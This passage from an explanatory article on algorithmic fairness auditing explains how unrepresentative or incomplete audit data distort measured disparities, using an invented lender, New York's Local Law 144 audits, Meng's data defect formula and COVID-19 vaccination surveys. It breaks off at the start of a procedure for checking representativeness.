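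In lending, the true outcome is whether the borrower repays, which can be observed only if the lender approved the loan. The auditor's 4,000 records contain 2,640 approvals and 1,360 refusals, and the refusals will never have a repayment history. The model's decisions therefore determine which outcomes are missing, and they are missing for 32% of group A's records and 40% of group B's.

The gap is most awkward for the true positive rate:

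true positive rate = approved and repays / (approved and repays + refused but would have repaid).

Nobody knows how many refused applicants would have repaid. An auditor who drops every case without an outcome sets that number to zero, so the true positive rate comes out at 100% for both groups however the model behaves. Suppose 90% of approved borrowers repay, which is 1,836 people in group A and 540 in group B. If half of the refused applicants in each group would also have repaid (480 in A and 200 in B), the true positive rates are 1,836 / 2,316 = 79% and 540 / 740 = 73%. The audit data don't show whether half is the right share for either group.

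The lender could learn more by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, at the cost of some bad loans. An auditor could instead look at how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but those lenders also chose whom to approve.

Vecchione and colleagues note that measuring the accuracy of a hiring decision requires knowing how well a rejected candidate would have done in the job. Employers can't observe this, but calculating selection rates doesn't require it.

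In other cases, the recorded outcome is a proxy for the one of interest. The child-welfare model is meant to find children whose rights are at risk, but it predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the developers chose this outcome from five candidates because the model predicted it best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because places run out, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The data do not distinguish these children from those who came to no harm. At the threshold in use, the model identified 73% of the children who were later separated from their families, but nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for children who came to harm.

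### Why auditors seldom draw a random sample

Random sampling requires a list of the target population, and often none exists. For example, agencies have no list of the children they don't know about. The systems themselves can also be hard to list. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but for most of them, no information is available about who runs them and whether they are still in use. An auditor would therefore have no list of systems in current use to sample from.

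Where a list does exist, the organisation that holds it usually decides what to release. In 2021 Eticas published an audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. The system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in 40 clinics and hospitals. The developer gave the auditors 2,874 records, all from one hospital in southern Brazil. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the model's positive predictions were correct for men but only 39.3% for women. This large gap may not hold at other hospitals, partly because each hospital's medical team negotiates its own alert thresholds.

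Better access tends to depend on someone with power over the deployer. Eticas got broad access to the child-welfare data because the international institution that had paid for the system prompted the audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but nobody published it. The findings became public only in 2026, without the name of the country.

European data protection law prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless a specific exception applies. A company may therefore be willing to share every decision its model made but have no record of which racial or ethnic group each person belonged to.

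Finally, people who commission audits usually want to know how a model will treat future applicants, who cannot yet be sampled. Vecchione and colleagues argue that general claims about a model's disparities always depend on an assumption about how closely the evaluation data will match the people the model is later used on.

### What auditors use instead

The most readily available substitute for data from the target population is often the data that developers used to build the model, which usually include outcomes. Vecchione and colleagues report that many auditors test models on the population in the training data, which may differ from the population the model will be used on. Two groups can fare equally well in the training data but unequally in use if new applicants from one group have different characteristics. Auditors rarely disclose their assumptions about how the two populations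 compare. Vecchione and colleagues give the example of a HireVue hiring assessment, in which the auditing firm ORCAA found no "bias". ORCAA's report gave no details of the dataset, so readers can't tell which applicants the finding covers.

Training data contain only the past cases that developers decided to keep. The developers of the child-welfare model excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information about their parents, from both training and testing. The government still scores these children every month. The exclusion also affects the audit, because Eticas measured disparities on the test data. Eticas found that predicted risk rose steeply with age and was highest for ages 14 to 17. If the test data contained no one over 15, the result for that age group must come from 14- and 15-year-olds alone.

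Public datasets cover only what their compilers set out to record. US mortgage records, for example, cover home loans but not credit cards. The people in standard face and voice test sets are often Western. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found three academic audits that tested commercial face or speech recognition on Indian users. In all three, systems that had performed well on Western benchmarks did much worse. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also cite a systematic review of audits of online platforms, in which 84% of the studies used Western samples.

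Volunteers represent people who heard about the study, had a reason to join and could manage the technical steps. In Europe, individuals can request their own data from a company and donate them to researchers, who can then study the company without its cooperation. Some audits based on volunteered data start by accident. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, though they had access to the same assets. Many others reported similar experiences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing. The complaints were reasonable grounds for an investigation, but couples with equal limits had no reason to post about them, so the number of complaints was little help in estimating how often the gap occurred.

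An auditor can also buy data from a broker, but the broker's file covers only the people it happens to have records of. They may differ from the target population, just as the people listed in the *Literary Digest*'s telephone directories differed from the electorate.

The remaining option is to invent cases. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers made-up CVs that differ in, say, the applicant's name, and count the replies. In the best-known one, two researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending four CVs to each employer. The employers and their replies were real, so the study represents employers who advertised in newspapers. It can't show the disparity among real applicants, whose qualifications differ in ways the researchers held constant. An auditor learns even less when the decisions are made up as well as the applicants, as has happened in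 New York.

### Which data New York's hiring law allows

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary that gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no pass mark. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as being about how tools behave toward "the actual population of job seekers".

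The rules that took effect on 5 July 2023 are looser than that. According to the text in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, an audit must normally use historical data, meaning data collected while an employer or agency was using the tool to assess people. The data may come from one employer or from several. Test data are defined only as data that are not historical. When it adopted the final version, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) added examples of when each kind is acceptable, which come to this:

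| The employer's position | Own data alone | Pooled with other employers' data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | None exist | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it, but has too little data | Not enough | Allowed if it contributes its own data | Allowed |
| Has used it and has enough data | Allowed | Allowed if it contributes its own data | Not allowed |

"Enough" data means enough for a "statistically significant" audit, but the rule doesn't define that phrase or set a minimum number of applicants. Statisticians use the phrase to describe results, not datasets. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page lists a comment from the vendor retrain.ai about adequate sample sizes and the definition of test data. On the same page, the hospital group NYU Langone reports receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796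 posted positions in one year. That is about 29 per position, so even a very large employer may have to combine positions before it can test anything.

The rule sets no minimum share of pooled data that must come from the employer. Suppose the invented lender recruits in New York with a screening tool bought from a vendor, and the tool selects 50 of its 100 male applicants and 25 of its 100 female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.50. The vendor's other clients have 9,900 applicants of each sex, and the tool selects 4,950 men and 4,455 women, a ratio of 0.90. The pooled audit covers 10,000 men and 10,000 women, with selection rates of 50% and 44.8%, and its ratio also rounds to 0.90. The lender can publish that figure as its own audit because it contributed its 200 records. An employer that has never used the tool can publish an audit based entirely on other companies' applicants.

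Pooling also affects the cut-off for tools that give a score. The rule uses the share of each group that scores above the sample median, and that median depends on whose data are in the pool. If all of one employer's applicants score above the pooled median, they all count as high scorers, even if the employer interviews only a few.

The rule also doesn't specify where or when the data must be collected. It does limit the use of pooled and test data, so Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) overstate the problem in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* when they say that the law has no data requirements at all. An audit has to be less than a year old, but the data in it can be older. They also suspect, from the population breakdowns in some published audits, that the applicants were not from New York. They recommend accepting only data from the last 12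 months, from hiring relevant to the city. Their company, Eticas, sells software for these audits, though this proposal would make compliance harder. The proposal would bring the data closer to current applicants, but it would also leave small employers with fewer cases and push more of them towards pooled and test data unless the city tightened those rules too.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the number of people in it and their selection or scoring rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object that this excludes the people the law is meant to protect. They cite the 2020 census, in which Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander women are 0.02% of New Yorkers and women of two or more races are 1.83%. Women and men of two or more races together make up 3.4%, so they would pass the threshold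 if counted as one category. For the smallest groups, removing the exclusion would mostly produce ratios based on very few people.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools. The data must be sufficiently representative in view of the system's intended purpose and must reflect the setting in which people will use it. New York's rule specifies acceptable kinds of data but not the population they should represent. Like New York's law, the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits, in this case of the largest online platforms. Under the European Commission's rules for those audits, an auditor who works from a sample must choose its size and the sampling method so that the sample is representative.

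### What employers in New York published

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each tool and position separately. They knew of no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching through careers pages, auditors' websites and search engine results. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

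Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so nobody knows how many audits there should be. The collection is itself a convenience sample, so its percentages describe only the audits that employers published and researchers found. Employers who published nothing may well have worse data.

Of the 44 reports, 33 (75%) used historical data and 7 (16%) used test data. The researchers could not identify the type of data used in the other 4 (9%). Those four reports do not seem to meet the rule, which requires the summary to give the source of the data and explain the data.

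Some of the test data had no connection to any applicants. In at least one audit, the auditor generated the scores with a standard Python function for random numbers. If such scores don't depend on group, about half of every large group will score above the median, and the impact ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the tool scores real applicants. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The rule requires a description of how test data were generated, but doesn't require the data to resemble job applicants.

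With historical data, Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much came from the employer whose website carried the audit. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained many identical figures, and the researchers think the reports probably repeat the same analyses. The rule permits this if each company contributed data or was new to the tool. Still, a JetBlue applicant who reads the company's audit learns something about a group of HireVue's clients and perhaps very little about JetBlue. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job either.

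In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants without these labels far outnumbered those with them. The rule requires the auditor to state how many people have missing labels, but not how the tool treated them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds on how far the missing labels could shift each impact ratio, and they recommend publishing the selection rate for unlabelled applicants as well. This would take almost no extra work, since the tool has already assessed these people. If that rate differed greatly from the rate for labelled applicants, readers would know that the labelled applicants were not representative of all applicants.

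The researchers also compared reports from successive years, but only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, while others used newer data, sometimes mixed with the old. When an employer reuses data, the yearly audit gives no information about the latest year's applicants. Without version numbers, readers can't tell whether the tool is still the same.

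### Whether anyone checks

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, the city department that enforces the law found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The city agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

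The department has since become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale lists hiring tools among the systems companies should now take stock of.

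Checking the published summaries would not reveal whether the data are genuine. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that auditors generally rely on what the audited company gives them. They suggest that regulators pick a small percentage of audited systems at random and examine them in full, running each system alongside its developers and the auditor. If employers had to register their audits, the city would have a complete list to draw from, so it could do this more easily than an outside auditor could sample applicants. Such checks could expose invented or selective data, but they would not make a pooled audit describe the employer that posted it, because the rule allows pooling.

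## What selection does to a measured disparity

The invented lender approved 50% of group B's applications over the year, but 60% of those in the auditor's records. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived a formula that splits an error like this into three factors. The formula works for any average, including a selection rate, which is the average when each approval counts as 1 and each refusal as 0.

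### Where the error comes from

The population has N cases, of which n are in the sample. For each case, G is the quantity of interest, here 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and R is 1 if the case is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. E is the average over all N cases, so E(R) is the sampled share, f = n/N.

The sample mean is the total of G over the sampled cases divided by the number of sampled cases, or E(RG)/E(R). Its error is therefore

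sample mean − population mean = E(RG)/E(R) − E(G) = [E(RG) − E(R)E(G)] / E(R).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation, ρ, times their two standard deviations. For R the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Calling the standard deviation of G σ, and dividing by f, gives

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

The correlation ρ measures how strongly inclusion in the sample is associated with the quantity being measured. It is positive if approved applications are more likely than refused ones to be in the records. The second factor depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample, and is zero when no one is missing. The third factor, σ, is the variation between cases. If the model approved every applicant, σ would be zero and a single record would give the right rate.

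For group B, N = 5,000 and n = 1,000, so the second factor is √(4,000/1,000) = 2. The standard deviation is 0.5 and the error is 0.10, so the correlation is 0.10 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.10. The auditor has 600 of the 2,500 approved applications (24%) and 400 of the 2,500 refused ones (16%). The correlation arises because online applications were more likely both to succeed and to reach the auditor, even though nobody picked records by looking at the decision. The correlation here could be at most 0.5, the value it would have if all 1,000 records were approvals, so 0.10 is larger than it sounds.

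The formula is exact however the sample came about. But the values must be recorded correctly, and Meng (2022), in *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*, adds that the sampled cases must belong to the target population. If the target is the decisions of a model introduced on 1 July, files from March are outside it, and the formula doesn't cover the error they cause.

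An auditor can't calculate the correlation from the records alone, because R is 1 for all of them. The auditor also needs an outside figure for the population. Meng calculated correlations for election polls after the votes were counted, and suggested using them as a guide to the likely errors in later polls.

### What the records are worth

A sample's effective sample size is the number of randomly drawn cases that would give an equally accurate estimate, measured by expected squared error. A random sample of m cases from a large population has an expected squared error of σ²/m. For group B, setting 0.25/m equal to 0.10² gives m = 25, so the auditor's 1,000 records give an estimate about as accurate as 25 randomly drawn applications would. For group A, where the error is 3 points, the 3,000 records are equivalent to about 250 randomly drawn applications.

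The usual 95% interval does not account for this loss, so the auditor's interval of about 4.5 to 11.5 points excludes the true disparity of 15 points.

More records of the same kind would make the result more misleading. Suppose the auditor obtained 10,000 records, half of the year's applications, with the same mix of groups and channels. They would include every online application from group B. The measured disparity would still be 8 points, but the interval would shrink to between 5.8 and 10.2. For group B, the second factor in the formula would fall from 2 to 1, but the correlation would rise from 0.10 to 0.20, because the records would include 60% of the group's approved applications and 40% of its refused ones. The effective sample size would still be 25. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

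For a given correlation ρ, the error also grows with the population when measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size. It equals ρ × √(N − 1), or about 7 for group B. If a national lender had 5 million applications from group B, the auditor held a million of them and the correlation was again 0.10, the selection rate would still be 10 points too high, but that would be about 224 standard errors. Random sampling prevents this because it keeps the correlation to around 1/√N, which shrinks as the population grows.

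Much smaller correlations can greatly reduce accuracy when the sample is a small share of the population. Meng used a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

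### When the two groups' errors cancel

A disparity is one rate minus another, so its error is the difference between the two groups' errors. The lender's auditor overestimated group A's rate by 3 points and group B's by 10, so the error in the disparity was 3 − 10 = −7 points. Equal errors would have cancelled. If group A's rate had been 3 points too high and group B's 10 points too low, the measured disparity would have been 28 points, which is 13 points too high.

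Equal errors in both rates can still distort the impact ratio. If true rates of 65% and 50% were measured as 75% and 60%, the disparity would still be 15 points, but the ratio would be 0.80 instead of 0.77, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The ratio is correct only if both rates are off by the same proportion.

Selecting records in the same way from each group does not guarantee equal errors either. In group B, approved applications were 1.5 times as likely as refused ones to be in the records. If the same were true of group A, its measured rate would be 73.6%, giving a disparity of 13.6 points and an impact ratio of 0.82, and the lender would pass the four-fifths rule. The odds ratio, which divides one group's ratio of approvals to refusals by the other's, would not change, because selection multiplies both of those ratios by 1.5.

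### What happened in the vaccination surveys

Auditors rarely learn the true figure, so the best evidence on the size of such errors comes from outside algorithmic auditing. In early 2021, US adults reported in several surveys whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

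| Survey | How it reached people | Responses | Overestimate, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations to active Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | About 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Online panel recruited by post, with internet access for those who lacked it | About 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

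These errors remained after each survey weighted its responses. The CDC's count was imperfect, but a 5% inaccuracy in it would change each error by only about 3 points. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Census survey's intervals almost always missed it, and the Facebook survey's were too narrow to have a realistic chance of containing it. The Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10.

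Education explains part of the error. Even after weighting, people without a college degree were under-represented in the Facebook survey by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census survey adjusted for education and race, and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May, so other differences must have contributed.

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the correlation in the Facebook survey averaged only about 0.007 between February and May 2021. A correlation this small can still reflect substantial selection, because the survey reached roughly one adult in a thousand each week and correlations are necessarily small when the sampled share is so low. On average, the survey estimated vaccination at 51%, compared with a benchmark of 40%. To produce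 that difference, vaccinated adults must have been about 1.6 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to be counted, close to the ratio of 1.5 in the lender's group B.

Facebook's partners intended the survey mainly for comparisons, which auditors also want, so Yang and colleagues tested whether the errors cancelled. Most of the error did cancel in the difference between women and men, where the median error was −3 points, compared with 18 points for the overall rate, and the effective sample size was 1,999 instead of 7. But the true gap was only about 7 points and the survey's estimate was about 5, so it still understated the gap by more than a quarter.

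Comparisons over time were even more accurate, with a median error of 0.7 points in the week-to-week change, because much the same people were over-represented each week. But small errors in the same direction add up. At 0.7 points a week, they reach nearly 10 points over 14 weeks, about as much as the error in the overall rate grew in that time. An auditor who gets a lender's data from the same source every year might likewise measure a one-year change fairly well but a ten-year trend badly.

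The surveys' comparisons between states were poor at first. Bradley and colleagues measured how well each survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed with the CDC's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The Facebook survey scored 0.31 in March and 0.78 in May, and the Census survey scored 0.26 and 0.74. Even within one survey, selection errors can't be assumed to cancel when groups are compared.

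Surveys outside the United States have also had large errors. In India, Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook survey, with 25,000 responses a week, overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points and had a median effective sample size of 2. A telephone survey with a random sample was still 14 points too high on average, probably because 45% of the people selected did not respond. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, a study of 34 German surveys, reports a median absolute error of 9.8 points.

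Some respondents may have falsely claimed to be vaccinated, and the formula can't separate the effect of those false answers from the effect of selection. False answers are less of a problem for auditors who take predictions directly from a model's log.

### Which measures survive which selection

The selection rate, used so far, depends only on predictions. Audits also use the true positive rate, the false positive rate (the share of would-be defaulters whom the model approves) and precision (the share of approved people who repay). The same selection can distort one of these measures without affecting another.

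Each measure is a share of some base: all applicants for the selection rate, people who would repay for the true positive rate, and approved applicants for precision. The sample gives the right share if, within that base, inclusion in the sample is unrelated to what the auditor is counting. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) states this condition formally for selection rates and error rates. Applying it within one group gives the following results.

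| Measure | Correct if inclusion is unrelated to | Selection on the outcome alone | Selection on the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | The prediction | Usually distorted | Distorted |
| True and false positive rates | The prediction, among people with the same outcome | Correct | Distorted |
| Precision | The outcome, among people with the same prediction | Distorted | Correct |

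For example, suppose that 90% of group B's 2,500 approved applicants would repay, and 50% of its 2,500 refused applicants would. Suppose also that the auditor could somehow learn all these outcomes.

| Applications in the data | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 50% | 64% | 17% | 90% |
| 20% of those who would repay, 60% of those who would default | 37.5% | 64% | 17% | 75% |
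| 60% of approved, 20% of refused | 75% | 84% | 37.5% | 90% |

Medical researchers deliberately select on the outcome in case-control studies, recruiting people with a disease and people without it separately, in whatever proportions are convenient. *Measures for concordance and discordance with applications in disease control and prevention* notes that this design can show how often a test detects the disease, but not how common the disease is. Similarly, if a hospital gave an auditor the records of every patient who deteriorated and of an equal number who didn't, the auditor could still compare a warning system's true positive rates between groups.

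The conditions apply within each group, so having data on a larger share of one group than of the other does not by itself bias the measured disparity. In general, though, the disparity is correct only if the condition holds in both groups.

Real selection often fits neither of the simple cases. The lender's records over-represent online applications, and approval rates differ by channel, so the selection rates are wrong. The true positive rate would still be right if the model approved creditworthy online and branch applicants equally often, and precision would be right if approved applicants from both channels were equally likely to repay, but an auditor has no reason to expect either.

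### When repayment is known only for approved loans

If the model makes every decision, outcomes are missing only for the applicants it refused, so selection depends on the prediction alone. As the table shows, this selection leaves precision unchanged, at 90% for both groups in the auditor's records. But it distorts the true and false positive rates, which both come out at 100% when the auditor uses only approved loans.

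Doctors call this verification bias. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, men usually get a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test result is above a threshold, so researchers know little about cancer in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that researchers who check only the people who test positive overestimate both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Statistical corrections exist, but they need confirmed results for at least some people who tested negative, and a lender has no such results if it never lends to anyone its model rejects.

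The auditor's precision of 90% still applies only to the records. Suppose that in group B, 92% of approved online applicants repay but only 77% of approved branch applicants do. The records contain 520 approved online applications and 80 from branches, which gives a precision of 90%. The full year had 1,300 approved online applications and 1,200 from branches, which gives 85%. Precision doesn't depend on the missing outcomes of refused applicants, but the shortage of branch records raises the measured figure.

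Precision also becomes unreliable if anything besides the audited model affects who gets a loan. A loan officer might turn down some applicants the model recommended because of something in the interview. If the officer can spot bad risks, the remaining loans will make the model look more precise than it is. Much the same happens when an auditor tests a new model on loans that an old model approved, because outcomes are available only for people the old model approved too.

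Goel and colleagues distinguish these cases. If past decisions were fully automated and the data include every feature the system used, an analyst can still learn how likely people with given features are to repay, provided such people were sometimes approved. If human decision-makers relied on unrecorded factors that also affect repayment, collecting more data of the same kind will not solve the problem. In medicine, *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, found that most studies had confirmed diagnoses only for nodules that surgeons removed. Surgeons tend to operate on the more suspicious nodules, so the AI systems' measured performance is probably optimistic, according to the review.

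Goel and colleagues also trained models with several fairness algorithms on data with missing cases. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, one algorithm produced an impact ratio of 0.83 in the training data but 0.74 in the test data. Part of this gap may come from overfitting, but a developer who looked only at the training data would have concluded that the model satisfied the four-fifths rule.

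Precision doesn't account for the creditworthy applicants a model refuses, so a lender with 90% precision in both groups could still be turning away a larger share of creditworthy applicants in group B than in group A. An auditor who has repayment data only for approved loans can compare precision, with the reservations above, but should not report true or false positive rates from those loans.

### Simulated audits with damaged data

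In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how the quality of audit data affects measured disparities. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage among 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They set aside 30% of each dataset for the audit and calculated a 95% interval for the disparity between racial groups. Then they degraded the audit data in various ways and checked how often the new estimates fell inside that interval. They ran each test on the models as trained and on versions with an artificially large disparity.

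| Change to the audit data | Estimates inside the original interval, average of four cases |
|---|---|
| Keep a random 30% of cases | 68% |
| Remove 1% of key values for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| Remove 5% of them | 32% |
| Remove 20% of them | 7% |

Losing 70% of the cases at random did about as much harm, on this measure, as losing 1% of the values of the five most important features in one group. The harms differed in kind, though, because losing cases scattered the estimates more widely but left their median inside the original interval, as the formula predicts when inclusion is unrelated to the prediction. Even so, when the true disparity was −7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 cases, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a disparity in the wrong direction.

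Missing values, by contrast, shifted the estimates. The simulated auditor ran the model on incomplete records, so the predictions were wrong. Meng's formula excludes this problem because it assumes correct values. The auditor overestimated the disparity when the groups had been nearly equal and slightly underestimated it when it had been large. Removing an important feature could hide a large disparity. Synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, gave the worst estimates. At most 8% of estimates from the three generators listed in the detailed results fell inside the original interval, and one generator made the groups look equal regardless of the true disparity.

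Zaccour and colleagues did not remove people according to the model's prediction or the true outcome, so their results don't show how common or how large errors like the lender's are. But they found that tables of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, with a little random noise added to protect privacy, usually gave accurate disparities if they covered at least 5,000 cases. A company can compile such tables from all its decisions, which could avoid errors like the lender's. The lender's approvals and applications for the year in each group are enough to calculate the 15-point disparity, which the auditor estimated at 8 points from 4,000 individual records. The auditor would have to trust the lender's counts, though, and could not use them to investigate why the disparity arises.

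## How to check whether a sample is representative

To check a claim that a sample is representative, an auditor has to know which population the claim refers to and in what respects the sample should match it. An auditor would probably compare group shares first, and the invented lender's 4,000 records pass that check, since group B makes up 25% of both the records and the year's applications. But the records have a different mix of channels from the year's applications, which is why the measured disparity is 8 points instead of 15.

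### What "representative" can mean

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued uses of the term in a series of papers that includes *Representative Sampling, III* (1979). Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list the six meanings they found. Some writers use the word as praise, without giving a reason. Some mean a typical case, and some use it loosely and describe the sampling method later. The other three meanings are more useful in an audit:

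- A miniature has the same proportions as the population. If 40% of group B's applications are online, so are 40% of group B's cases in the sample.
- Coverage means that the sample includes every relevant kind of case, in whatever proportions.
- Selection by a fair procedure means that nothing favoured some cases over others, as in a random draw. This describes how someone chose the sample, so a particular sample can qualify and still be lopsided by chance.

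To measure an average disparity without adjustment, an auditor needs a sample of each group that has the same makeup as that group in the population, at least for the features related to the prediction. The groups' relative sizes don't have to match the population's.

A sample used to search for failures needs enough cases of each relevant kind, including rare ones. Suppose 60 of group B's 5,000 applications come from people over 75. A proportional sample of 1,000 would include about 12 of them, too few to show much about how the model treats older applicants. An auditor looking for failures should take all 60, although any estimate of group B's overall selection rate would then have to be corrected for the extra older applicants.

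Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two aims using census data on 195,665 working Californians. They trained models to predict income on samples of 31,306 people. One sample was a miniature of the data by age, sex and race, and another, the coverage sample, favoured people who had few close neighbours in the data. The miniature produced a model almost as accurate as one trained on five times as many people, with a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912. The coverage sample produced a less accurate model, with an error of 0.8321, but a smaller disparity between white people and Native Americans, who were 0.9% of the data (0.16 against 0.24, where zero means no disparity). These were training samples, but an auditor faces a similar choice between accurate averages and information about rare cases.

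Datasets built for machine learning usually aim for coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading conference in 2021. They found that 61% described their data in terms of coverage, 14% described them as a miniature, and about 9% simply asserted that they were representative. An auditor who reuses such a dataset shouldn't assume that its proportions match those of any population.

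Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, show that the word "representative" can mislead when used without qualification, and conclude that it can "rarely stand alone". In the 1920s the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for a study of American life, partly because they wanted a city "as representative as possible". They then left its Black residents out of their results, which newspapers reported as a portrait of the country.

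No sample can match its population in every respect. The match would have to hold for every variable and every combination of variables, and nobody can check them all, so someone has to decide which features matter.

### Random selection or balance

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a sample is representative because of how researchers select it or what it contains. In the mid-1920s the International Statistical Institute accepted both random selection and purposive selection, in which researchers choose cases that match the population on known features.

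Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued for random selection. He mainly criticized a purposive sample that Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had drawn from the Italian census. Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, recounts that they picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the averages of seven important variables almost exactly equalled the national ones. Neyman showed that the sample differed substantially from the country on other important variables. This example isn't clear evidence against matching a sample to known averages, because 29 districts is a very small sample. Neyman pointed out that Gini and Galvani could have done better with a larger number of Italy's 8,354 communes.

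Neyman called a sampling method "representative" if it produced intervals that missed the true value no more often than a stated rate, whatever the population was like. This view dominated for decades. Johnson and Jackson wrote in a 1959 textbook, quoted by the polling firm Langer Research, that the elements of a representative sample "must have been chosen at random".

In the 1970s the statistician Richard Royall revived the case for balanced samples, by which he meant samples that have the same average as the population on every feature related to the quantity of interest. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, defends this view. Random selection guarantees good results over many samples, but a researcher has only one, and it may be unbalanced. For example, the US National Comorbidity Survey came about as close to random sampling as a large survey can, but its core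 sample was 47.5% male, compared with a reference figure of 49.1%, and the researchers adjusted for the difference. Zhao argues that such corrections make sense only if the sample's composition matters.

Zhao's other argument, which is more relevant to audits, is that when random selection is impossible, researchers can't use the theory behind it to improve a sample, so they tend to take whatever is convenient. On the balance view, they can name the features that matter, debate the list and collect evidence on each one.

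Checking balance can miss differences in features that are not on the list. The statistician Margaret Hogg, whom Chasalow and Levy quote, said that only a random sample lets a researcher argue "from representativeness which has been tested, to representativeness where no test is possible". Meng's formula supports her claim, because random selection keeps the correlation between being sampled and a feature's value small, even for features that nobody has recorded.

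Brewer recommends combining random selection with balance, and statisticians can now draw at random from among samples that are already balanced. An auditor who can select at random should do so and then check the balance, because files go missing after selection. An auditor who can't select at random has to rely on balance alone, and that check can miss differences in features the auditor didn't list.

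### A procedure for the check

1. List the features that could affect the prediction and the features that could affect whether a case reached the audit. A feature that does both can distort the selection rate. For the lender, the channel is one. The way a branch files its paperwork might be another, but an auditor who looked only at the model's inputs would miss it.
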